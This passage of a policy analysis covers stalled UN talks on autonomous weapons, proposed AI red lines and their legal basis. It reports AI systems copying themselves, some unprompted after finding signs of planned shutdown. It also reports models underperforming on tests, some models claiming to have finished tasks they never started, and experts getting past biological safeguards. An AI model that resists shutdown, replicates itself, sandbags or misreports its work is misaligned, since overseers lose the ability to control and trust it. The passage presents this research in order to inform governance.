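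The only recent counts of support for a treaty from outside the campaign come from journalists. Reuters reported in November 2026 that around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules within a short time, in a story The Jerusalem Post ran as *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. BriefTea's digest puts the number at more than 100. The CCW has 128 members, so more than three-quarters of them seem to have wanted binding rules. Neither outlet listed the countries, and reporters have to decide how to count governments that are open to binding rules but not yet committed to them.

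Support seems to shrink as the commitment grows. Roughly 160 governments vote for the resolutions, 135 voted for a paragraph on future negotiations, and about 100 backed binding rules in Geneva. These numbers are not strictly comparable, because the General Assembly has 193 members, and some that voted yes there do not belong to the CCW and could not have been among the 100 in Geneva.

### Whether the second tier widened support

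Before 2021, the main demand was for a general ban on fully autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch counted 30 countries that had called for one by August 2020. About 100 countries wanted binding rules in 2026, which suggests that adding a regulated tier more than tripled support.

The comparison is unfair to the earlier campaign, however, because the two numbers measure different things. In 2018 the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of about 120 mostly developing countries, told the GGE that a legally binding instrument was urgently needed. Many of its members had never individually called for a ban, so they would not be among the 30. A 2018 count of governments that wanted binding rules of some kind might already have reached around a hundred. There are no roll calls from that period to confirm this, because the Assembly did not vote on autonomous weapons until 2023.

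A better test is whether governments that rejected a general ban later accepted the two tiers. The regulated tier should appeal to countries that already own autonomous weapons they consider lawful, such as guns that defend ships against missiles. A general ban could outlaw those weapons, but a two-tier treaty would let armed forces keep them, subject to limits.

France and Germany fit this description. In 2017 they proposed a non-binding political declaration. By 2022 they had proposed their own version of the two tiers, and in 2025 they voted for the paragraph that mentions the two tiers, as did the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Australia. The second tier probably widened support most among cautious governments like these, and it gave them and campaigners a common outline to discuss. Stop Killer Robots, which began by campaigning for a ban, now describes the two tiers as common ground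 among states.

But these governments accepted only a way of sorting weapons. France and Germany had doubts about a binding treaty in 2017 and still had them in 2026, according to BriefTea's summary of the Guardian's account. The countries with the most at stake moved even less. The United States helped to table draft articles in 2023 but voted against the two-tier paragraph in 2025, while Japan and South Korea abstained. If the second tier had removed the main objection of governments with advanced weapons, these countries should have changed their positions.

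The ICRC took its own position in 2021, which gave governments a respected institution to follow. On 5 October 2023, its president and Guterres jointly called on states to conclude a treaty by 2026, and the first committee vote came less than four weeks later. The wars in Ukraine and Gaza also made the subject more urgent. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) traces the current calls for a treaty to the growing use of autonomous weapons, especially drones, in these and other conflicts.

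One weakness of the war explanation is that yes votes have stayed level since 2023 while the weapons have spread. Support may have levelled off because only about 30 governments were left to persuade. But some of the countries closest to the fighting were among the least willing to vote yes. Poland abstained on the 2025 resolution, and Ukraine has no recorded vote on it, even though it voted on another resolution about military AI the same day. The war seems to have given these countries a reason not to commit themselves.

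The second tier probably helped several European governments accept the idea of some prohibitions. There is much less evidence that it persuaded any government that did not already want a binding treaty to support one.

### The consensus rule

The record best fits the explanation that several governments value these weapons too much to accept binding limits, and that the consensus rule lets any one of them block an agreement. Human Rights Watch argued in January 2024 that a handful of major military powers had repeatedly used the rule to block proposals for a treaty. Two months earlier, the CCW's members had given the GGE a mandate that did not extend to negotiations.

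If the consensus rule were the main cause of delay, a large majority would want a treaty, a few objections would be enough to stop it, and the majority would move quickly where no state had a veto. The first two conditions clearly hold. About 100 of the CCW's 128 members wanted binding rules in November 2026, but the Review Conference left open whether any future measures would be binding. Russia blocked the conference's agenda on the first day in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

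The third condition has not been met so far. The General Assembly could have opened treaty negotiations by a vote. In 2024 it instead set up consultations in New York, open to all states, including those outside the CCW. In 2025, 135 governments voted for the paragraph on negotiations, which would have been enough to start them, but the resolution left the matter for later. The consensus rule therefore explains why the texts from Geneva are weak, but not why the majority hasn't written a stronger one elsewhere.

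The majority may simply have been waiting for the GGE's mandate to run out at the end of 2026. Governments that wanted a treaty had reason to wait until then before giving up on a forum that included Russia and the United States. Even Stop Killer Robots was urging governments in late 2025 to use the remaining sessions and then launch negotiations at the Review Conference. If they are still waiting in 2028, a more convincing explanation will be that they are reluctant to make a treaty without the countries that build the weapons. Some have negotiated other weapons treaties outside a consensus forum, so they know it is possible.

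### Opposition from military powers

Campaigners usually blame the delay on a few governments. After the GGE agreed its report in September 2026, Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Reuters lists Russia, the United States and Israel as opponents of binding rules. India is often listed too.

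If this explanation is right, the same governments should oppose a treaty in every forum, and the talks should speed up when one of them relents. Russia fits the first prediction. It has voted against every General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, opposed the paragraphs on the two-tier approach and on negotiations, and used procedure to delay meetings in Geneva. Israel has been almost as consistent, though it abstained in 2023.

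Changes in the US vote had little effect on the pace of the talks. The United States voted yes in New York in 2023 and 2024, but the CCW came no closer to negotiating a treaty in those years. This was probably because the US could vote yes and still block binding rules in Geneva. After the US switched to voting no in 2025, the GGE still finished its report the following September.

India fits the description of a permanent obstacle least well, and its record shows that treating it as one would be a mistake. It voted against the first resolution but for the third, and it supported the two-tier paragraph. Its abstention on negotiations shows that it still has doubts, but Nepal and Japan also abstained. Reuters did not name India among the opponents in November 2026.

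A list of four countries is also too short. China, a leading military power, abstained on the resolution and on both paragraphs. If France, Germany and the United Kingdom did resist binding rules in 2026, then excluding Russia from the talks would not have produced a treaty that all the others would sign. A government with private doubts has little reason to voice them while Russia is objecting loudly, because Russia takes the blame and the doubtful government gets the result it wanted. So the real number of opponents could be much larger than the number of no votes.

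### The military value of the weapons

The simplest explanation for the opponents' objections is that they expect autonomous weapons to help them win wars. If so, resistance should be strongest among countries that build the weapons or expect to need them soon. These countries should accept rules they already follow but refuse rules that would require them to give something up.

The voting patterns are mostly consistent with this explanation. Reuters describes the opponents of binding rules as big arms-producing nations. Six governments voted for the 2025 resolution but abstained on both key paragraphs. Five of them are close to a hostile or much stronger power: Latvia, Lithuania and Romania on NATO's eastern side, and Japan and South Korea near China and North Korea. The sixth is Paraguay. Poland and Ukraine did not support the resolution. It is unlikely that so many of the hesitant countries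 are in those two regions by chance.

Being in danger does not determine how a country votes. Estonia and Finland both border Russia, and Pakistan has a powerful rival in India, yet all three voted for the resolution, the two-tier paragraph and the paragraph on negotiations. Argentina voted against the negotiations paragraph although it is not a leading maker of autonomous weapons, and Belarus probably followed Russia. Alliances and general attitudes to the UN also affect votes.

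The terms governments were willing to accept are stronger evidence. In the 2025 committee vote, no state opposed the UN General Assembly paragraph affirming that international law applies to autonomous weapons, and the United States voted for it. Nine states abstained, including Russia, China, India and Israel, though some of them may have done so because the paragraph also covers human rights law. The US then voted against the paragraphs on the two tiers and on negotiations. In September 2026 the whole GGE accepted a report that mostly restated existing duties, and in November some of its members refused to promise a binding instrument. Governments agreed easily enough on rules that would have changed nothing for the objectors, but not on rules that might have required the objectors to give up a weapon or a way of using one.

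Governments that saw military value in autonomous weapons could stop the talks in the CCW only because it decides by consensus. In a forum that decides by majority, they could have voted no and stayed out while the others went ahead.

### Disputed definitions

Governments have argued for years about what an autonomous weapon is, and some have insisted that they could not negotiate rules without a definition. If the lack of a definition was the real obstacle, the talks should have sped up once governments agreed on one.

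In September 2026 countries did agree on a definition, which came close to a natural experiment on whether the lack of one was holding up negotiations. New Vision's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report, presented the text accepted by 128 countries as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Eleven weeks later the same countries met at the Review Conference and settled for two more years of discussion. ABC News reported that Russia's opposition had softened even that agreement. The objectors still had other arguments against negotiating after the definition was agreed.

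Eleven weeks is a short time for governments to change a policy, and Türkiye's reservation about the definition suggests that the announced position was less firm than it sounded. A defender of this explanation could say that the governments had agreed on the wording but still disagreed about which weapons it covers.

Even so, the arguments about definitions look more like a result of the underlying conflict than a cause of it. The definition determines which states' weapons the rules cover. A government that wants to keep its missile defences or loitering munitions unrestricted has reason to argue for a narrow definition, and it will object to each draft until those weapons are excluded. It would probably accept the same vague wording if the rules did not threaten its interests.

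### Distrust over compliance

A government might be willing to give up autonomous weapons if it could be sure its rivals would too, but it has good reason to doubt that. A weapon that needs a person's approval to fire may look identical to one that does not, and a software update could quickly turn one into the other. A missile can even fall inside or outside the GGE's definition depending on the instructions an officer gives it.

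The public disputes have mostly been about the definition, the wording on human control, the choice between "shall" and "should", the role of observers, and whether the result would be binding. This suggests that distrust is not the main cause of delay. If it were, governments would have fought hardest over verification, including inspections, access to software, and what to do about cheating. The opponents would have offered to accept limits if others could prove they were keeping them. Governments that mainly feared cheating would surely also have objected more to the rolling text, which left each state to review its own weapons.

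The absence of a fight over verification is not conclusive, since negotiations in the CCW never properly began and governments tend to leave enforcement until late. Distrust may also be part of why governments value the weapons. Lithuania and South Korea could reasonably fear that a treaty would bind them but not the army across the border. Their abstentions do not show whether they want the weapons in any case or only as long as a neighbour might have them. An offer of limits with credible inspections could help show which, because a government worried only about cheating would have a reason to accept it.

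## What the proposed AI red lines would forbid and how a breach would be recognised

Inspectors can check compliance with a ban only if they know what counts as a breach. For AI red lines, this depends mostly on whether governments forbid an ability, an act or an outcome. An AI model that could copy itself to another company's computers has a dangerous ability, even if it never uses it. Making the copy is an act. The outcome could be that the copies spread until nobody can find and delete them all. A ban on an ability will cover many harmless systems, while a ban on an outcome may not be breached until little can be done about it.

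The FAQ on the Global Call for AI Red Lines website, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA*, gives examples of possible lines. The table compares three of them with the nearest lines in the IDAIS statement that scientists signed in Beijing in 2024, as quoted in DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development 'red lines'* (2024).

| Subject | Campaign's example: no systems that are or do this | What the example covers | Beijing statement |
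|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replication | "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization" | Development and deployment | No system "able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance" |
| Weapons of mass destruction | "facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction", or violate the biological and chemical weapons conventions | Deployment | No system should "substantially increase the ability of actors to design" them, or violate the conventions |
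| Loss of control | "cannot be immediately terminated if meaningful human control over them is lost" | Development | No system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence" |

Only states can join a treaty, so they would have to impose these rules on companies through their own laws. A ban on development applies even to a company that trains a model without releasing it, while a ban on deployment applies to whoever puts the system to use. None of the examples targets a person who asks a chatbot for help with a weapon, though other laws cover that.

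The weapons example therefore has a gap, because a company could train a model with dangerous biological knowledge and still comply as long as it did not deploy the model. "Deployment" might not include use by the company's own staff. In September 2026, the *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) from CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect called for safety requirements that explicitly cover internal deployment ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI).

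### Self-replication

Researchers mean quite different things when they say a model has copied itself. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024), a model qualified if it started a separate working copy of itself on the same computer after a person told it to. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) requires a complete copy on other machines, made without human supervision. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has the most demanding definition of the three, under which models copy themselves "without being explicitly prompted to do so".

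The campaign's phrase "without explicit human authorization" does little to clarify whether its self-replication example forbids the act of copying or the ability to copy. A person can approve or refuse a particular copy, but authorisation makes less sense for an ability, since a model that can copy itself on request has nearly everything it needs to do so unasked. Read literally, the example forbids any model that can carry out the steps alone, including one that always waits for its owner's approval. The World Economic Forum (2025) instead describes the forbidden behaviour as "engaging in unauthorized self-replication", which is an act. But governments could enforce a ban on the act only after a model had copied itself, and by then they might struggle to find the copy.

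The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* uses 20 evaluations to measure a model's ability to copy itself and survive independently on the internet. It identifies four things a model would need to do: obtain its own weights (the numbers learned in training that make it work), acquire money or computing power, install itself on new machines, and stay there without people regaining control. Each evaluation tests one piece of this in a sealed environment, with simulated versions of services such as payment processors and cloud companies.

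The institute first tested seven leading models. The best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 evaluations, and on nine of them when given the hardest versions of the tasks. The models were good at renting computers and handling cryptocurrency, but they failed completely at a simulated identity check of the kind banks use and struggled to set up copies that would keep running.

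The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the evaluations, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. AISI still thought these models unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions, because they were weakest at the later stages and would have had to complete all the stages in sequence undetected. It also had no evidence then of a model trying to replicate spontaneously. In May 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reported that models could break into other computers and copy themselves there without human help. The paper warns that people with few resources may soon be able to release such systems deliberately, so the rule would have to bind criminals as well as AI companies.

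RepliBench is better at ruling replication out than at detecting it. A model that cannot do one of the essential tasks probably cannot replicate, but AISI points out that a model that can do each task separately might still be unable to combine them. The tests therefore become less informative as models improve. Failures can also mislead, because some models reported finishing tasks they had not begun, and others refused to continue after detecting that the environment was simulated.

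The scores don't show where a limit should go. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) describes a similar problem with self-improvement, which came up at a closed meeting of 76 experts in London in December 2025. The participants expected any limit on it to be contentious because AI already helps to build AI.

A limit can be good even if it is arbitrary. Nuclear regulators, for example, set a tolerable yearly chance of a serious accident, though they could also defend a somewhat higher or lower number. But they have decades of operating records to help them estimate the danger, while nobody knows how likely a model that scores 60% on RepliBench is to escape, or how much more likely a model that scores 80% would be to do so.

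### The Fudan experiments

In December 2024, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two AI systems had crossed the replication line. Each system combined a freely downloadable model, one from Meta and the other from Alibaba, with software that let the model type commands into a computer. The researchers told each system to "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device" and then left it alone. The Alibaba model succeeded in nine of ten attempts and the Meta model in five of ten, and neither ever refused. In one failed attempt, the system shut down its own model while trying to clear an obstacle.

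The result was surprising because OpenAI and Google had given stronger models their lowest risk rating for self-replication. The companies had tested separate skills that replication would require, while the Fudan team tested the whole process under easy conditions. The models started in the folder that held their own files, already had permission to use the computer, and had to copy files, start programs and fix errors. Critics replied that ordinary computer viruses have copied themselves for decades, and that a model that copies itself on its owner's machine, at its owner's request, has not escaped.

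The team's follow-up study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), set a harder task. Each system had to log in to a separate target device, install any missing software, transfer its files and start a working copy. For safety, the "device" was a sealed virtual environment on a single server. Of 32 systems, 11 succeeded at least once in ten attempts. The success rate rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters, small enough for a personal computer, to 70% for one with 123 billion.

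The follow-up also tested whether systems would copy themselves without being told to. Some did so after coming across signs, while working on an unrelated task, that people intended to shut them down. This appears to contradict AISI's later statement that it had no evidence of spontaneous replication, though the institute may not have counted behaviour in a scenario that researchers had designed to provoke it.

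*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and rated the evidence on replication "speculative". Only two studies covered replication, and their findings conflicted.

The disagreement is more about what the red line means than about the facts. The Beijing signatories wanted no system to be "able to copy" itself without human approval and assistance. The Fudan systems had approval but needed no assistance, so the team can reasonably argue that the systems crossed that line. If the line is meant to stop a model that can survive on the internet while people try to remove it, the experiments showed very little. If a treaty had used the literal wording, models that anyone can download would have breached it on the day governments signed it, and no government could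 have recalled them.

### Weapons of mass destruction

The campaign's word "facilitate" sets a very low bar for the weapons line, because a chemistry textbook or a search engine can also facilitate weapons development. The Beijing wording, "substantially increase the ability", is easier to apply because it implies a comparison between what people can do with the AI system and without it. Researchers make this comparison in "uplift" studies, in which one group attempts a task with AI and another with ordinary resources.

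AISI ran such a study on viral recovery, a laboratory procedure for producing live virus. It asked people without relevant expertise to write instructions for the procedure. Those who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible version as those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds differ from probability, so if 10% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 34% of the AI group would have.

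Other AISI tests show the same trend. Models first outperformed human experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments in mid-2024, and by late 2025 the best scored almost 90% higher than the experts. In the institute's internal studies, novices with access to a model could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks. Models were still poor at some complex work, such as designing plasmids (rings of DNA used in genetic engineering) from start to finish.

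This amounts to a breach if "facilitate" has its ordinary meaning. Under "substantially increase", a government would first have to decide how much a feasible set of instructions matters when the person must still obtain materials, do the work and avoid detection. No responsible researcher will ask volunteers to go further and make a weapon. Uuk and colleagues note that realistic tests of the most dangerous properties may be impossible under responsible research practices, so strong evidence can be lacking even when a model is dangerous. A regulator who insists on direct proof that a model can help someone build a biological weapon may get it only from an attack. Even then, investigators might not be able to tell how much the model had contributed.

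Safeguards complicate the matter because they can change what a system does for its users without removing the model's underlying ability. According to the campaign's FAQ, Anthropic and OpenAI rated the biological risk from their newest models between medium and high in their own 2025 assessments. Several companies have added protections against this risk, including training models to reason about safety rules and monitoring conversations as they happen. AISI's experts took 10 minutes to get past the biological safeguards of one leading system and more than seven hours to get past those of another released six months later.

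The improvement is large, but AISI has found ways around the safeguards of every system it has tested. This is a problem for one proposal from the London meeting, that AI systems be "strictly forbidden from producing responses" that could help malicious actors develop these weapons. If a single harmful answer counts as a breach, every system AISI has tested would probably be in breach. Governments could instead specify how much skilled effort the safeguards must withstand. That rule would be more useful, but it would turn an absolute prohibition into a matter of degree.

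For open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, a government would have to judge the ability itself, and do so before release. Users can easily remove the models' trained refusals and switch off any monitoring, and the developer cannot repair weaknesses in copies that others have downloaded.

### Loss of control

The campaign's nearest equivalent to a red line on loss of control is the "termination principle", which would forbid developing any system that people cannot shut down immediately once they lose control of it. The obvious test is to order a shutdown and see whether the system stops. Most models would pass today simply because they run in a company's data centre, where engineers can switch off the computers.

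The shutdown test is weaker evidence of what would happen in an emergency. China's 2022 paper on autonomous weapons used a similar criterion, but a munition is a single object that engineers can launch on a test range and try to recall. Whether people can stop an AI model depends on where its copies are, what permissions it has acquired and what would fail if it were shut down. A model that passes the test could become impossible to shut down within days if someone connects it to a power grid.

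There is also no agreed description of the outcome the principle is meant to prevent. Uuk and colleagues define loss of control as a developer's inability to reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour, which could cover much ordinary misbehaviour. They also cite a scale that other researchers proposed in 2025, based on how severe the consequences are and how hard they are to interrupt. "Deviation" is low on both measures. "Bounded" loss of control is severe, but people can interrupt it. "Strict" loss of control is severe and persistent.

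A red line at deviation would be crossed constantly and soon lose its meaning. If the line were set at strict loss of control, a government might no longer be able to enforce anything by the time it could establish a breach. Bounded loss of control seems a sensible compromise, since the harm is serious and people can still act, though officials in the middle of an incident may not know whether it is bounded. Waiting to find out could allow it to become strict. Uuk and colleagues warn that in the worst cases people may be unable to detect the incident, attribute it to a system or recover from it. They therefore regard monitoring after release as necessary but insufficient.

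The alternative is to look for warning signs in the laboratory. Uuk and colleagues examined eight, including deception, self-preservation, replication and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its success is measured. They rated the overall evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the strength of the evidence rather than the likelihood of the event. Most of the studies used artificial situations, and none gave strong grounds for predicting real-world behaviour. The review focused on systems from mid-2025 or earlier, so its verdict is out of date for current models.

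Some models could also hide the warning signs by deliberately underperforming on tests. In AISI's tests, models could do this when told to, sometimes subtly enough to be hard to catch. AISI's detection methods worked less well on a larger model doing a more complex task. By late 2025, AISI had not found a model deliberately underperforming unprompted, but the possibility makes it less reassuring when a test finds no warning signs.

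Participants at the London meeting suggested drawing the line earlier, at developers' actions. As The Future Society reports, some would ban systems that update their own weights while in use. Others would deny advanced models direct access to the hardware they run on and to large financial or cloud services. An inspector could check compliance with these rules before anything went wrong by examining a model's accounts and permissions.

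The participants recognised that a capable model might get around such restrictions, for instance by persuading people to act for it. A more immediate problem is that a strict ban on access would prohibit products that many customers want and that have so far caused little harm. Companies already sell AI agents that use cloud services, and AISI found that people increasingly trust agents with tasks such as transferring assets.

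### The thresholds companies set for themselves

At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, leading AI developers pledged to set out their own thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework describe such thresholds as levels of dangerous ability, along with the precautions each company will take when a model reaches them.

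These thresholds differ from red lines because they apply "unless adequately mitigated". A company whose model reaches a threshold may continue if it adds enough protection, whereas a red line would forbid the system outright. The strictest thresholds come close to a ban. According to the campaign's FAQ, OpenAI promised that if a model reached a critical level of ability in cyberattacks, it would "halt further development", but only until it had specified adequate safeguards.

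In 2025, OpenAI's critical threshold for self-improvement covered both an ability and an outcome. A model would reach it by being the equivalent of a superhuman research scientist, or by making AI progress about five times faster than in 2024 for several months, so that a new generation of models took roughly four weeks. OpenAI rightly called the outcome a lagging indicator. By the time anyone could confirm it, the company would have gone through several generations of models, each possibly harder to understand than the one before.

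Companies can also revise their thresholds. An earlier version of OpenAI's framework treated "self-replication with minimal human instruction" as a critical risk, as Pan and colleagues noted in 2025. By May 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* referred to "past versions" of both OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies that tracked autonomous replication as an ability requiring safeguards. This implies that the companies had since dropped it or given it less weight, while models were getting better at replicating. They may have had good reasons, such as believing that other abilities are more dangerous or give earlier warning. But a government that had relied on the old threshold would have lost it without being consulted.

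The campaign's organisers, CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, want governments to build on these documents. In their September 2026 statement, they complained that companies "set, measure, and judge their own limits" and asked governments to turn those limits into a common threshold for self-improvement that independent bodies would verify. This would be easier than starting from nothing, because the companies have already done some of the technical work, but the companies would have to agree on what they are measuring. OpenAI, Google and the Fudan team reached opposite conclusions about replication largely because they ran different tests.

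### Comparison with the weapons test

The GGE's narrowest prohibition doesn't apply to a weapon with even one lawful use, and a similar test for AI would forbid almost no models. A model that can help with a biological weapon can probably also help with a vaccine, and a model would copy itself using much the same skills that engineers use to install software. The campaign's examples avoid this problem by ignoring lawful uses, so they would forbid systems with considerable value. This gives companies and governments a reason to oppose them that they wouldn't have for opposing a ban on a weapon with no lawful use.

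The two kinds of ban also require opposite kinds of proof. Participants in London proposed prohibiting military AI that cannot distinguish combatants from civilians or assess proportionality. A manufacturer could respond by demonstrating those abilities in trials, though that would be difficult. Under the replication line, a developer would have to show that its model lacks an ability. A model's failure on a test is weak evidence of that, because the testers may have given it poor tools or too little time. When AISI improved only the software around one model, the model's score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points.

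The GGE's other main test, whether forces can anticipate and limit a weapon's effects in the circumstances, may suit AI better. It would let a regulator approve a model for use on isolated computers but forbid the same model when it has access to its own weights, a bank account and the open internet. Inspectors could check those conditions without first agreeing on everything the model can do. The test would fail if a model could change its own circumstances, so regulators would still need replication tests to determine when they could no longer rely on this approach.

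## The legal basis for weapons bans and for AI red lines

Diplomats who want to ban indiscriminate autonomous weapons can cite law that governments opposing the ban already accept. Campaigners for AI red lines can do the same for weapons of mass destruction, which several treaties and a Security Council resolution cover. For AI self-replication and loss of control over AI, they have to rely on much more general duties, which courts have developed mostly in cases about pollution and human rights.

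### Indiscriminate and cruel weapons

Article 35 of Additional Protocol I forbids weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering", meaning injuries worse than an army needs to inflict to put a soldier out of action. This rule helped justify the CCW's ban on blinding lasers. The rule has little bearing on autonomous weapons, because a bullet does the same damage whether a person or a machine chose the target.

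Article 51 is more useful because it forbids indiscriminate attacks, including those with a weapon that "cannot be directed at a specific military objective" or whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the Protocol requires. The GGE's rolling text has a separate prohibition for each of these two grounds.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state to determine, when it studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. The state does not have to publish its conclusion. The duty covers only weapons and methods of warfare, so a defence ministry does not have to review a language model it buys to draft letters. The United States, India and Israel have not joined the Protocol, although the US reviews its weapons under its own policy.

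Lawyers turn to the Martens clause for cases that no treaty covers. It is named after the Russian delegate who proposed it at the Hague peace conference of 1899. The modern version, in Article 1 of the Protocol, leaves people under the protection of custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Human Rights Watch has argued that letting machines decide to kill people offends humanity and public conscience.

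Governments disagree about whether the Martens Clause can make a weapon illegal on its own. In the 1990s the United Kingdom argued that the clause only prevents anyone from treating the absence of a treaty as permission, so an opponent of a weapon still has to find a customary rule against it. Russia thought that later treaties had made the clause obsolete. Mohamed Shahabuddeen, a judge at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), read it much more broadly and argued that it gives considerations of humanity legal force of their own. On the British reading, the clause is a good reason to negotiate a ban on weapons that target people, but it does not itself ban them.

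### The 1996 nuclear weapons opinion

These views came up in a case about nuclear weapons, the best test so far of whether general rules can produce a weapons ban. The General Assembly had asked the ICJ, the UN's main court, whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. The Court answered with a non-binding advisory opinion.

The International Court of Justice (1996) rejected the idea that a weapon needs authorisation to be legal. State practice showed that weapons become illegal through prohibitions, so the countries that considered nuclear weapons illegal had to identify a prohibition that covered them. Some cited the bans on poison in the Hague rules of 1899 and 1907 and the Geneva Protocol of 1925. The Court replied that states had always understood those bans to cover weapons whose main effect is to poison or asphyxiate. It also thought that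 treaties restricting the testing, possession and deployment of nuclear weapons might foreshadow a general prohibition but did not amount to one.

A customary rule requires both consistent practice and a shared belief that the law demands it. By 1996, nobody had used a nuclear weapon in war for 50 years, but governments were deeply divided over whether this reflected a legal duty. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* (1996), the UN General Assembly had called every year, by a large majority, for a convention banning their use. The Court took this as evidence of what many governments wanted, but it did not find a customary ban, partly because other governments still strongly supported nuclear deterrence.

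That left IHL. The Court named two cardinal principles: states must never use weapons that cannot distinguish civilian from military targets, and they must not cause combatants unnecessary suffering. Few weapons seem harder to reconcile with these principles than a nuclear bomb. Yet the judges concluded only that using one would "generally" be unlawful, and they could not decide about "an extreme circumstance of self-defence" in which a state's survival was at stake. They split seven to seven on this conclusion, which passed on the president's casting vote. Three of the seven opponents had also rejected the finding, supported by the other eleven judges, that no universal ban existed, so these three presumably wanted a stronger conclusion.

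The United Kingdom argued that a low-yield nuclear weapon used against warships on the high seas might kill few civilians. The Court did not endorse this example, but it could not conclude that every such use would be illegal. Autonomous weapons are much easier to defend on these grounds, since many of them already operate at sea with no civilians nearby. The general rules can therefore make many uses of a weapon illegal without making the weapon itself illegal, and a government that wants to ban the weapon itself will almost certainly need a treaty.

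The opinion is a reason to doubt that UN votes will create binding law by themselves. The yearly resolutions on autonomous weapons also pass despite objections from states that build the weapons. A large vote for AI red lines would have the same weakness if the United States or China opposed it.

### Weapons of mass destruction

As the Court noted, governments have usually outlawed weapons of mass destruction through specific treaties. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention forbids its members to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention does the same for chemical weapons, but also bans any use of them and requires members to destroy their stocks. Both treaties apply in peacetime, and almost every state has joined both.

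The conventions handle dual use by looking at purpose. A laboratory may keep a dangerous germ to make a vaccine, but not to make a weapon. This works fairly well for germs, because inspectors can ask whether the type and quantity fit the stated purpose. The test is harder to apply to an AI model, because a model has no quantity and the same copy can help both a vaccine researcher and a terrorist.

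Rules on assistance are a better fit for AI red lines. The Chemical Weapons Convention bars members from assisting "anyone", "in any way", to do what it prohibits. The equivalent clause in the Biological Weapons Convention mentions only help to states, groups of states and international organisations. Both treaties also require each member to stop people on its territory from making the weapons.

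Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, partly fills the gap on individuals and private groups. The Council passed it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so it binds every UN member, including those outside the conventions. States must prohibit non-state actors from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and from helping others to do so. They must also control "related materials", a term that includes technology covered by relevant treaties and arrangements or by national control lists. A government could put the weights of a dangerous biological model on such a list without waiting for a new treaty, but the resolution doesn't clearly require it to.

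Suppose a chatbot gives a user a workable method for making a nerve agent, and he starts buying the ingredients. He has probably committed a crime if his country has passed the criminal laws that the Chemical Weapons Convention requires. The chatbot's developer usually has not, because an accomplice must generally know about the crime or intend to help. The developer's government breaches the convention only if its controls were inadequate, and no treaty specifies what adequate controls on a chatbot would be.

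A red line would add most to the law on chemical and biological weapons, since it could forbid a company to deploy a model that gives substantial help with such weapons, even if the company never meant it to. It would have to specify how much help is too much, because the conventions contain no number or test for that. It would also need its own inspectors for biological risks, because the Biological Weapons Convention, unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, has no inspectorate.

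Existing law gives less support for an AI red line on nuclear weapons, because the International Court of Justice found no universal ban on them in its 1996 advisory opinion and the Non-Proliferation Treaty accepts five states as nuclear powers. A rule that no AI may help to design a nuclear weapon would impose a new legal restriction on those states' own laboratories, unless it exempted defence work.

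### Self-replication and the duty of prevention

No treaty forbids AI models from copying themselves. The nearest general rule is the duty to prevent transboundary harm, which goes back to an arbitration over a Canadian smelter whose fumes damaged farms in the United States. In 1941 the arbitrators held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state. In 1949, in a case about mines in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights.

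In July 2025 the International Court of Justice explained the duty at length in an advisory opinion on climate change. Some governments had argued that it covered only direct damage to a neighbour. The Court disagreed and applied it to global harm that builds up from the acts of many states and companies. The duty begins with a risk of significant harm, which a government assesses by combining how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. The government must then act with "due diligence", which includes the following:

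- passing rules for public and private operators, and monitoring and enforcing them;
- seeking out the scientific information it needs to judge the risk;
- assessing dangerous activities before they go ahead;
- notifying and consulting other states where their co-operation is necessary.

A state must use all the means reasonably available to it to prevent harm, so a state with more money and expertise has to do more. It does not have to succeed. It can be in breach before any harm occurs, because responsibility depends on the wrongful act and not on damage. Only a claimant seeking reparation has to prove that the breach caused damage.

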